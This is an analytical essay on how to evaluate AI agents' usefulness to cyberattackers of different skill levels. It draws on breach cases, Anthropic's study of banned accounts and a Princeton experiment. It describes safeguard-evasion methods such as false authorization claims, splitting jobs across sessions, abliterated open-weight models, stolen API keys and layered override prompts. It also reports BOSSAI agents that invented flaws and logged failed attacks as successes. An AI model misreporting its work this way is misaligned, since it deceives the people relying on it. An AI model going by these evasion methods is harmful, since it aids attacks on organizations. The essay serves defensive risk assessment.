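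The first row includes older models because attackers do not need the newest one. OALABS notes that the models in the breach were at least a generation behind the best available. Anthropic found that the attackers whose operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 all used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Fable's stronger safeguards may have kept the attackers away, but the attackers may also have found the other models good enough.

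If an expert wrote the prompts, the test would measure what an expert could do with the agent rather than what an ordinary user could. An expert can tell when an exploit has nearly worked and suggest what to try next. Experts may also run into fewer refusals. Cisco Talos found attackers splitting a risky job across several sessions, and one group built a platform that replaced obviously malicious verbs with neutral ones. A professional tester would struggle to fake a beginner's confusion, so evaluators would do better to recruit actual beginners.

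Turning off the classifiers would have made little difference to this attacker, since they rarely stopped him. It could make a large difference with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Its classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and those two tasks were most of what he needed. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A test has to include that second answer, because the block protects no one if Opus 4.8 gives a beginner working attack code. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known security flaws with its safeguards disabled, but that score does not measure how many a subscriber would find.

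Testing the model without the vendor's scaffold would cause the opposite error. In a plain chat window, the attacker would have had to run each command himself, paste back the output and work out which error messages mattered. Claude Code did all of this for him. Even switching between working scaffolds can matter, as Zhang and colleagues found with Opus 4.5, the model the attacker used. A beginner depends on the scaffold more than an expert, who could write a replacement.

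### How close the published tests come

Anthropic tests its models against malicious coding requests and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable, which is available to everyone, has more safeguards than Mythos, which is limited to vetted users. For each test, Anthropic chose either Mythos, because it better reflects the model's underlying abilities, or Fable, because it matches what general customers get.

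The agent tests combined malicious requests with benign security tasks and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either an attacker or a defender. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models and continued to help with the other tasks. Because this result is for Mythos, it is mainly evidence about the model's own training to refuse, whereas a Fable customer would also face the classifiers. In a separate behavioral audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify, the kind of claim the attacker in the 14-company case relied on.

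The available refusal rate for the model he used comes from a related test, in which the agent operates a computer's screen and keyboard. Without additional protections, Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 each refused about 88% of malicious requests, according to HackerNoon. Sonnet 4.5 refused about 86% and Haiku 4.5 about 78%.

Yet Claude recorded only nine policy violations in the attacker's sessions. This count differs from the refusal rate because Claude may have declined some of his requests without recording a violation. Many of his individual steps would also have looked harmless, and he had a cover story and could reword any request that failed. A test that scores one response to each clearly malicious request will give a reassuring result, but the attacker was rarely in that situation.

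There is less evidence on what the product adds to the model. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic compared its chat product, claude.ai, with the bare API. Safety instructions in the product's system prompt, the text that the scaffold sends with every conversation, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Anthropic found the same with Mythos 5.1. These were chat tests, so the size of the effect could be different in a coding agent. But the instructions are part of the scaffold, so an ordinary customer can't remove them, while someone who writes a new scaffold on the API can leave them out. This is good evidence for matching the test to whoever controls the scaffold.

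Stronger refusals can make a product less useful to defenders. On cyber-related test cases in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In early testing of Fable 5.2 across claude.ai, Claude Code and a third product, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, nearly all the blocks that disappeared were false alarms. But a classifier that let more attacks through would also block less, so an evaluator would have to run the same malicious requests against both versions to check. Fable 5.2 came out only ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a test of a product as shipped can go out of date quickly.

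### When anyone can download a better scaffold

One objection is that ordinary users can replace the standard product with a scaffold that somebody else built for hacking. Anthropic says public tools such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the scaffolding that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025.

A hacking campaign in autumn 2026 shows how little a user may need to add. The hacker used Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating agents, with the Chinese model DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of work. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that it cost about $5,000, or $50 per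 successful break-in.

This hacker may not have been a beginner. The instructions set out preferred tactics, which takes some knowledge, and an expert in a hurry can also write a short prompt. But the hacker did not have to build the scaffold, and a beginner could download the same one.

The campaign also shows why the test needs many ordinary targets. If an attacker had an independent 8% chance of getting into each site, trying 30 sites would give about a 92% chance of getting into at least one, though a success rate of about 8% would look poor on a benchmark. An attacker willing to rob any company can skip the well-defended ones, so an agent's failure against a single hardened network is weak evidence about the danger from this kind of attacker.

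Evaluators can best answer the objection by updating the configuration as public tools improve. They can give beginners the most popular free scaffolds as well as the standard product, and treat whichever gets them further as the ordinary user's configuration. They would have to do this more often than every six months, the interval in Anthropic's 2025 policy, because the Cairn campaign began on September 25 and had passed 100 victims within about a month.

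Refreshing the tests fixes only part of the argument, though. The argument also assumes that control of the scaffold is a good guide to the other settings, and neither case fits that assumption well. The man who breached 14 companies did serious harm with almost no control over his scaffold. Anyone who downloads Cairn gets full control of a scaffold without gaining any skill. For users like these, testers should consider the safeguards and the amount of human expertise as carefully as the scaffold.

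An attacker using a downloaded scaffold that calls Claude through the API still has to get past Anthropic's classifiers and account monitoring, but not if the scaffold runs an open-weight model. OALABS thinks an attacker could probably repeat the 14-company campaign with a less restrictive model such as Kimi, and Cisco Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored one. A developer can test its own product to decide whether its safeguards work, but a good result may only mean that beginners switch to another model.

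## Skilled misusers who build their own scaffold: the BOSSAI operation

BOSSAI was a set of 12 AI agents that its operator built and aimed at hundreds of organizations in 11 countries, according to *BOSSAI*, which the cybersecurity company Acronis published on November 4, 2026. Although he seems to have had far more technical skill than the man who breached the 14 companies, he too had to find another model when his first choices refused.

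Investigators could again read the attacker's records. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis found what looked like a misconfigured development server. It held more than 90,000 files, including about 9 gigabytes of logs, chat histories, hacking tools and victims' data. The researchers then watched the operation for 12 days.

### How the operator divided the work

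Nine of the 12 agents were active during that time, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026). Some maintained servers or developed tools, while others looked for weaknesses or carried out attacks. The operator gave them open-source penetration-testing platforms. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that he could assign tasks and follow their progress through the chat apps WeChat and LINE. Reusable instructions carried procedures and target details from one campaign to the next, and several tools ran without approval prompts.

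The agents couldn't communicate with each other, although Acronis calls this setup a mesh. The operator pasted one agent's output into another by hand, as The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports. A scaffold normally passes results between agents. Because the operator did this himself, any task that needed two agents could go only as fast as he could read and paste.

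He had also told the agents not to bother him, so they made decisions he would probably have disliked. For example, they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. They reported flaws that did not exist, recorded failed attacks as successes and produced more material than he could easily check.

### Which models he used

Commercial models helped the operator build his infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their refusals included lectures on cyber law. He ended up running the attacks almost entirely on "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. He hosted these himself on rented graphics chips. Acronis found that the abliterated models were less effective and short of computing power.

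Other attackers have split the work similarly. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found an attacker who used several AI platforms but ran the attack phase mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, inside an open-source agent called Hermes. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who used the same combination and notes that Western platforms refused offensive tasks.

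The BOSSAI case doesn't show that commercial safeguards reliably stop skilled people. Several models asked the operator to prove that his requests were legal, and refused when he didn't. Acronis doesn't know what they would have done if he had forged a letter from a client. In the logs that Cisco Talos studied, a simple claim of permission was usually enough. In a separate campaign in July 2026, attackers who broke into Taiwanese government systems also got past a model's safeguards by presenting the intrusion as an authorized test. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026) reports that they stole more than 2,500 personnel records, using up to eight agents at a time. The researchers couldn't tell which model the agents used, so the case doesn't show whose safeguards failed.

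### What succeeded

BOSSAI's agents collected data or got into systems at about 10 organizations, all in Taiwan, Mexico or Thailand. *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026) adds that the agents attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in. They had only scanned or queued targets in at least eight other countries when the researchers looked. The agents therefore succeeded against about 40% of the organizations they attacked, or at most a few percent of the hundreds they targeted. To compare a test result with this operation, an evaluator has to decide whether a target that the agents scanned but didn't attack counts as a failure.

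In the most serious confirmed theft, the agents took emergency dispatch records from seven districts of Taipei, including incident times and street-level locations. They also used a default password to get into the database of a company that makes fire-dispatch technology. In Thailand they selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions and took data from three universities. In Mexico they compiled about 206,800 home phone records from government statistics, postal code lists and telecom data, which was closer to automated research than to hacking. Reyes points out that none of the successful techniques was new.

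It's less clear whether the agents stole medical data. Acronis lists such theft in its summary, but The Hacker News notes that the detailed account of a Taipei patient platform shows only that anyone could have viewed the records without logging in.

Taiwanese investigators have since described the people involved differently. UDN's news report *駭客入侵消防系統竊救護資訊 轉售殯葬業搶生意牟利* says investigators questioned three suspected hackers in November. Two have technical backgrounds and allegedly worked together, while the third belonged to another group. The investigators allege that the suspects had used BOSSAI since April to take emergency-call data from the National Fire Agency and the fire department of Taoyuan, a city near Taipei. The suspects then allegedly sold the data to funeral businesses, which used it to reach bereaved families before their competitors.

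These are allegations, and Radar Digital cautions that nobody has shown that the three suspects took part in everything Acronis documented. If they are true, Acronis underestimated how many people were involved and how far the attack got. It was highly confident that the attacker was a single person, and it had not confirmed any access to the national agency's login portal. The group would also have had a buyer for what it stole, which the man who breached the 14 companies never seems to have found. A test that ends when the agent obtains the data would not show that difference.

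### An agent that runs on other people's models

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for another custom attack agent. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their entire working prompt, believing a real model would carry it out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the request defined about 74 tools for jobs such as finding targets, breaking into web applications and copying databases. The prompt allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

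The operators looked for models that other people had left open to the internet, or used stolen API keys, so the victims paid for the computing. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), this also gives the operators anonymity and protects them from account bans. If a provider closes the account, the victim loses it and the operators look for another.

Protection from bans may be worth more to them than the free computing. If each step uses 10,000 tokens, a full run of 100,000 steps would use a billion, about 14 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network. At the same average price per token, the run would cost about $2,300, which a professional criminal could afford. Price matters more to someone who runs many copies, and stolen access can cover those charges for a while. In some cases, the charges have exceeded $100,000 in a day, according to Google's threat report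 as described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

The operators still have to use whatever models they can find. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models on one's own hardware. Many of these servers probably run open-weight models small enough for an ordinary machine. A stolen key can give access to a much stronger commercial model, but only until the owner notices the bill or the provider notices the behavior. A realistic test of this agent would cut off its model access without warning and make it continue on a different model, to measure how much progress the scaffold can preserve.

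Symantec's evidence mainly shows how the agent was designed. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so 100,000 steps is only what the agent was allowed to take, and nobody has shown it completing a run that long. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many operators or victims there were. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people or programs looking for open models and exposed files, or trying stolen keys. The requests are evidence of demand for other people's models, but they are of little use in judging how well this agent works.

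### Two configurations for one attacker

The natural way to represent a skilled misuser is to test a commercial or hijacked model in a custom scaffold, with specialist tools and many parallel attempts. The safeguards would stay on, and an experienced person would keep trying to get past them. The Symantec agent fits this description well. Its prompt used several layers of instructions to try to override a commercial model's safety controls, partly by presenting credential theft as routine software work.

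This configuration only partly fits the BOSSAI operation, because the operator attacked with models that had no working safeguards. An evaluator needs a second configuration to cover him.

| Setting | Stronger model, safeguards on | Weaker model, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | A commercial model on a paid, stolen or hijacked account, with refusals, classifiers and monitoring active | The best open-weight model that someone has altered to stop refusing |
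| Scaffold | Written for attacks and revised after each refusal | Written for attacks, with a commercial model's help |
| Tools and permissions | Specialist security tools, no approval prompts | Specialist security tools, no approval prompts |
| Compute and attempts | Many parallel agents, until the account closes and the operator finds another | Many parallel agents, within the limits of rented hardware |
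| Human help | An expert who lies about authorization, rewords requests and splits up jobs | An expert who passes results between agents and checks them |
| Target environment | Many ordinary networks | Many ordinary networks |

The attacker will use whichever configuration works better. Suppose a commercial model would get into 60% of some set of networks without safeguards, and 15% with safeguards that an expert has done everything possible to get around, while an altered open-weight model would get into 20%. The safeguards would reduce this attacker's success rate from 60% to 20%, which is a large benefit. But a developer that tested only its own model would report 15% and slightly underestimate the danger. Reducing the 15% to 5% would make no difference to this attacker, who would already be using the open-weight model.

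He could also do better than either figure by combining the models, as the BOSSAI operator did. The commercial models refused to attack anyone but helped build the system that the other models used for attacks. They would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of explicit attack requests. To measure what they contributed, an evaluator could ask two groups of experts to build a scaffold for the same altered model, one with a commercial model's help and one without, and compare how well the finished agents perform.

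BOSSAI's results are probably a poor guide to what the second configuration can now achieve. Its operator was short of computing power, but SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered versions of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 through a browser or an API, so customers no longer need to rent and manage hardware. The company's co-founder argues that defenders need such models to imitate attackers. The service also blurs the distinction between a misuser on an API, who can't remove a model's safeguards, and someone who changes open weights. A customer can now write a scaffold around an API model whose refusals someone else has already removed.

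### How much the scaffold adds

These cases give little support to the idea that a good scaffold can make up for a weak model, though the scaffold is supposed to be a skilled misuser's main advantage over an ordinary user. The man who breached 14 companies used a standard product and a strong model, while the BOSSAI operator built an elaborate system around weaker models and reached about 10 organizations. The two men had different targets and different amounts of time, so comparing the counts doesn't show how much the scaffold mattered. Measuring that would take an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold.

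The clearest numbers of this kind come from ordinary programming, where Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%, though other studies found smaller gains or none. That 9.5-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 1.46, which could matter to someone who attacks many targets. If a better attack scaffold did the same for an agent that gets into 8% of sites, its success rate would rise to about 11%. Against 1,200 sites, roughly the number in the Cairn campaign, that would mean around 40 more break-ins. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over from repairing software to attacking it, but because it could have effects on this scale, an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a difference of a few points.

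Security companies say the scaffold matters more in security. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso, which found that scaffolds can affect an agent's red-teaming performance as much as the model does. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* draws a similar lesson from a benchmark of eight AI systems. Both findings are plausible, but companies that sell security products have an interest in showing that a model isn't enough by itself.

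Scaffolds can also make an agent safer. *EvoSafeHarness* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and searches for the best safety rules and code to put around it. On one benchmark, this reduced the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 10.0% and lowered the agent's usefulness by 3.3 points. Against an automated attacker that could refine its prompts up to 16 times, the average success rate stayed below 20%.

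A misuser who writes a new scaffold would leave this protective layer out, just as they can leave out a vendor's safety instructions. The 35.6-point difference is only a rough guide to how much protection disappears, because the method also defends against instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which is a different threat. But the difference is far larger than those between coding scaffolds, so escaping the vendor's scaffold could matter more to a skilled misuser than having a better one.

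### Why specialized scaffolds can help more

Most coding benchmarks give the agent one code repository and one problem to fix. Any competent scaffold lets the model read files, edit them and run tests, so a better one may add little. It may add more when the task is to search a large company's software for security flaws. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, explains that general coding agents follow one hypothesis at a time. They fill their context window, the text a model can take in at once, after covering a small part of the code, and then lose information when the scaffold compresses that text.

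Cloudflare's own scaffold starts with three agents that study the software in parallel. It then assigns a separate agent to each type of attack, and further agents try to disprove the findings. Saved results let hundreds of investigations continue across runs without sharing a context window. Cloudflare is describing its own system and offers no controlled comparison, but the design is a specific reason to expect larger gains on this kind of work.

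The agents that try to disprove findings could have helped the BOSSAI operator a great deal. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 possible flaws, of which 20 are real, and flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. The operator gets 116 reports, of which only 18 are correct. If a second agent running the same model then keeps 90% of the correct reports and rejects 90% of the false ones, the operator gets about 26 reports, of which 16 are correct. The operator misses two more real flaws but has about 90 fewer reports to check, most of them false. A benchmark that counted only the real flaws found would score the scaffold slightly lower with the second agent than without it.

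### Whether stronger models need less help

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a scaffold to correct. How much this matters depends on the length of the task. Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right and fails each step independently with probability e. Its chance of finishing is (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose also that a good scaffold catches 60% of the mistakes, whichever model it runs.

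| Model and task | Chance of finishing with a basic scaffold | Chance of finishing with a good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (5% errors per step), 20 steps | 36% | 67% |
| Stronger model (0.5% errors per step), 20 steps | 90% | 96% |
| Stronger model (0.5% errors per step), 200 steps | 37% | 67% |

With the better model, the scaffold's benefit falls from 31 points to 6 on the 20-step task, but returns to almost exactly 31 on a task ten times as long. This calculation treats mistakes as independent, which real ones aren't, and a stronger model may also catch more of its own mistakes, leaving fewer for the scaffold. Still, based on this arithmetic, scaffolds will probably look less and less important on old benchmarks, while attackers who take on longer jobs continue to benefit from them.

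The model made a very large difference on AISI's hardest network, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A better scaffold could not raise Astra's success rate there, but it might make the attack faster, cheaper or harder to detect. A scaffold built by an expert for that network might have helped Sol, but the test did not include one.

An evaluator could measure the scaffold's contribution by running the same model first in a standard scaffold and then in an expert's attack scaffold, with equal token budgets and the same targets. The evaluator would need to repeat the comparison for each major model, because attackers can reuse their scaffold when a better model comes out. Cloudflare designed its scaffold so that it can swap in whichever model is currently best, and a skilled misuser can do the same on the day a model is released. Developers therefore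 need attack scaffolds ready to run on a new model before they release it.

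## What 832 banned accounts show about skill and tools

The 14-company breach and BOSSAI suggest that beginners use the standard product and skilled attackers build their own systems, but two cases can't show how common that pattern is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that an attacker's skill only weakly predicted the account's risk score, which complicates designing tests around types of attacker.

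### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the accounts. The company banned others during the year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail about what the user had done. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains from observations of real attacks (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage. Phishing, for instance, is a technique for getting into a network. The 13,873 matches covered all 14 tactics.

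A match doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers 793 of the same attackers, the matches cover both people who asked for code to perform a technique and people whose agents carried it out. Someone who requested a script to search a victim's computer could get the same match as someone whose agent did the searching, although the second person handed over much more of the attack.

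Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm and which interface the user had chosen, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Among interfaces, the API and Claude Code scored highest because they can automate actions. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools.

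Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the result zero. Suppose a user has clear criminal intent and working malware but no known victim, and scores 25, 25 and 0. Multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 50. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that accounts like this would stay visible to investigators. The resulting score is closer to a ranking of which accounts deserve attention, and they acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

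### Which signs went with higher risk

The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk, and so were the other possible guides, except the stage of the attack.

| Possible guide to risk | Result across the accounts |
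|---|---|
| Skill | Correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score |
| Number of techniques | Correlation of 0.27 with the score |
| Platform | No statistically detectable difference between chat, the API and agentic coding tools |
| Stage of attack | Average score of 56.4 for users who got help with lateral movement, against 46.8 for everyone |
| Control of the scaffold | No measurement |

Guru and colleagues removed the skill points from the total before calculating the first correlation, so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself. A correlation of 0.28 means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

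The true correlation may be stronger, because random grading errors weaken the measured one. If half of the variation in Claude's skill grades and 70% of the variation in the other score were real, and the rest were noise, the true correlation would be 0.28 / √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.47. Errors in the skill grades are quite likely, since a beginner can have another AI write the prompts, as the man who breached 14 companies may have done. Even a correlation of 0.47 would leave more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

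Lateral movement means going from one machine to others inside a network after breaking in. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, got Claude's help with it, while 560 used Claude to write malware. Other work that usually follows a break-in, such as extracting stored passwords, was three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole sample. These users also did the same ordinary preparation as everyone else, so an evaluator couldn't identify them from their malware requests.

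The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Verizon reports that less than 1% of the 793 users in its data were rated high or critical, so nearly all of the change was from low to medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average would need to rise by only about 0.6 standard deviations to produce this change, or 6 points if the standard deviation is 10.

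Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. Better models could also explain some of it. The score includes how much the model can contribute, so a user who made the same requests of a stronger Claude might score higher. Attackers also seem to have changed what they asked for, and more of them used Claude after getting into a victim's systems. Searches for valid accounts inside those systems rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so attackers don't seem to have tried more things.

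### A platform is not a scaffold

The platform result looks like evidence against matching tests to whoever controls the scaffold, because the choice of software might seem unimportant if people who used chat, the API and Claude Code were about equally risky.

But people on the same platform can use very different scaffolds. About 80% of the users misused Claude Code. Some may have run it unmodified, as the man who breached 14 companies apparently did, while others connected it to attack tools and had it run most of an operation. On the API, one person may write a few lines of code and another may build a system that coordinates dozens of agents. The platforms' averages could be identical even if control of the scaffold made a large difference within each platform.

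The scoring makes the result harder to interpret. Chat users get fewer points for their interface, so they must have scored higher on something else to reach similar totals. They may have been just as dangerous in other ways. Chat users may also have to do something more alarming before investigators document their accounts in detail, which would keep the less alarming ones out of the sample.

### Sorting by control and stage

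The findings about skill are a stronger objection. An evaluator who assumes that ordinary users only write phishing emails, and tests network attacks only with experts, will miss beginners who ask an agent to do both. The "skilled misuser" category also treats control of the scaffold and expertise as a single trait, but free tools such as Cairn can give that control to people without the expertise.

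An evaluator could instead sort tests by what the attacker controls and the stage of the attack at which they use AI. The first would set the model, safeguards, scaffold and tools, and the second would set the task and the agent's starting point. The evaluator could then give the same agent to beginners and experts to measure, rather than assume, how much expertise adds.

Where a test starts can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent gets into 10% of networks and, once inside, steals the important data half the time. A test that starts outside the network would record a 5% success rate, but an attacker who has already bought a stolen password could succeed 50% of the time with the same agent. Starting some runs with the agent already inside the network would measure the later stages separately.

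The accounts give moderate support to sorting by stage. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but the gap from the overall average was less than 10 points on a 100-point scale and is based on 54 people. Some of the gap may come from the scoring itself, because Guru and colleagues say their system gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. They checked that skill wasn't being compared with itself but describe no such check for stage. The marker may also not last, since Anthropic says it is already losing value as more attackers use AI inside networks.

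Anthropic expects the scaffold to be a more durable sign of danger. Its main example is the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100. Several low-risk users used more than 30, so the number of techniques can't explain the group's higher score. The group's ability to chain steps together with little human input is a good explanation, but it comes from one exceptional attacker, not from a comparison of scaffolds across the sample.

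Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a suspected Russian espionage group that had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. In another case, an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it. These cases make it more plausible that different kinds of attackers now build similar agents, although Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they aren't typical.

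The company may already have the data for a better test. It could grade each of the 832 accounts on how far the user had changed the scaffold, and count how many actions the agent took between human instructions. If those measures predicted confirmed harm better than skill did, that would be a good reason to put control first. For now, the case for putting control first is a reasonable hypothesis, with much less evidence behind it than the finding that skill is a weak guide.

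Knowing who the attacker is would still help in choosing the target environment. The Russian group pursued particular government bodies and drone makers, so a test for it needs a specific, defended network. Many ordinary networks suit a test for opportunists such as the ShinyHunters affiliates.

Expertise may also matter more to success than these scores suggest. A beginner and an expert can both ask for 16 techniques, but the expert may get more of them to work. Anthropic's results are therefore compatible with Cisco Talos's conclusion that skill largely determines what attackers achieve.

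### Attackers the accounts miss

Everyone in the sample was caught, and investigators had enough evidence to describe what each account did. So careful attackers are probably underrepresented, which could make skill look less important than it is. For example, if an expert divided 30 techniques among three accounts and investigators didn't connect them, the expert would appear as three people with 10 techniques each, fewer than the average beginner in the study. The sample also can't show what share of all misuse involves beginners, or how many attackers gave up after a refusal.

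Anthropic supplied the accounts, designed the score and used its own model to grade skill. Verizon's outside analysis relies on the same data, though Verizon can compare it with its own breach records. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques these attackers used AI for when getting into networks, yet Verizon found that phishing's share of actual break-ins had barely changed over several years. Heavy use of AI for a technique is therefore weak evidence that the technique now works better.

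Verizon also found that, in the median case, ATT&CK already listed 55 malicious programs or security tools that used the same technique. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. For most of these attackers, testing speed and volume on familiar methods would be more realistic than testing the ability to invent new ones. Verizon warned that AI was advancing quickly enough to make its assessment obsolete by the time it was published, so it would be a poor reason to leave harder tasks out of a test today.

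Repeating the study won't be straightforward. Anthropic has used the results to expand its detection of high-risk techniques, so a later sample could contain more of them even if attackers behaved the same way. The ATT&CK catalogue has also changed. Its April version split "defense evasion", the largest category in the study, into two tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In June, Guru and colleagues complained that ATT&CK had no entries for an agent that runs a whole attack or decides for itself where to go next. MITRE added AI-enabled techniques in October, which may help. Researchers would need to map the old accounts to the new catalogue before comparing them with later ones.

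The largest gap in the data is open-weight models, because Anthropic can't see what people do with them. Someone who uses Claude to prepare an attack and another model to carry it out, much as the BOSSAI operator split his work between models, will look like a low-risk user who only writes code. Lateral movement may therefore look rarer than it is because some attackers used other models for the later stages. A person who retrains an open-weight model and never opens a Claude account would not appear in the data, even though they control more of the agent than anyone in the sample.

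## What an attacker can add with eight GPU-hours: the Princeton experiment

A developer can't watch what people do with open weights, but researchers can try what those people might do and measure the results. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a group based mostly at Princeton University, used about $36 worth of computing to test five ways of making an open-weight model better at hacking puzzles.

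Wei and colleagues imagined an attacker who could learn from the agent's successes and failures but couldn't use a stronger model or any outside source. They wanted all the improvement to come from the model itself. An expert's notes would have made it harder to tell how much the model contributed, which could matter to a court deciding whether a developer is liable for harm.

### An agent as two loops

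Wei and colleagues describe an agent as one loop inside another. The inner loop is the usual exchange, in which the model sends one command and the scaffold returns one result per round, for up to N rounds. If the model runs out of rounds, the outer loop erases the record of what it did and starts a new attempt, for up to k attempts in total. Both loops stop as soon as the agent succeeds.

Suppose an agent has three attempts of 20 rounds each to decrypt a file. It might spend the whole first attempt on the wrong cipher. It starts the second with no memory of this, so it could make the same mistake again. If it instead picks the right cipher and finishes on the twelfth command, there is no third attempt.

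The attacker can change five things:

1. The number of attempts, k.
2. The number of rounds in each attempt, N.
3. The prompt. After a failure, the model reads the record of what it did and writes advice for the next attempt, with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try.
4. The model's weights. The attacker runs the agent on practice puzzles, keeps the successful attempts and fine-tunes the model on them.
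5. The workflow, which is the part of the scaffold that determines how the agent plans, calls tools and chooses between possible replies. The model writes a new version of this code, the attacker scores it on practice puzzles, and the model sees the score before writing the next version.

Only self-training requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. A skilled misuser on an API can make the other four changes, so the experiment is relevant to more people than those who download models. More attempts, more rounds and better prompts use compute during the attack, while self-training and workflow refinement use it beforehand.

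### The puzzles and how to score them

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and the NYU CTF Agent, a scaffold that other researchers had written for "capture the flag" (CTF) puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text called a flag, and the agent wins by submitting it. Wei and colleagues removed the scaffold's option to give up.

Wei and colleagues used three sets of puzzles. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high school students, NYU CTF has 200 university-level puzzles, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions. Ten of the 100 InterCode puzzles didn't work, for example because they relied on servers that had since shut down. The researchers split the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for the test. The attacker's budget was eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, enough to run one chip for eight hours or four chips for two.

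To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, they ran the agent n times on each puzzle (12 by default), counted the successes, c, and calculated

pass@k = the average over all puzzles of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If the agent solves a puzzle in 3 of 12 attempts and the attacker can afford 4, there are 495 ways to pick the 4, and 126 of them contain only failures. So pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%.

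The choice of k can greatly change the result. An agent with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@12 of about 46% and a pass@30 of about 79%. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for o3 used 12 attempts and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30, so the same agent would have seemed much more capable under Anthropic's rule.

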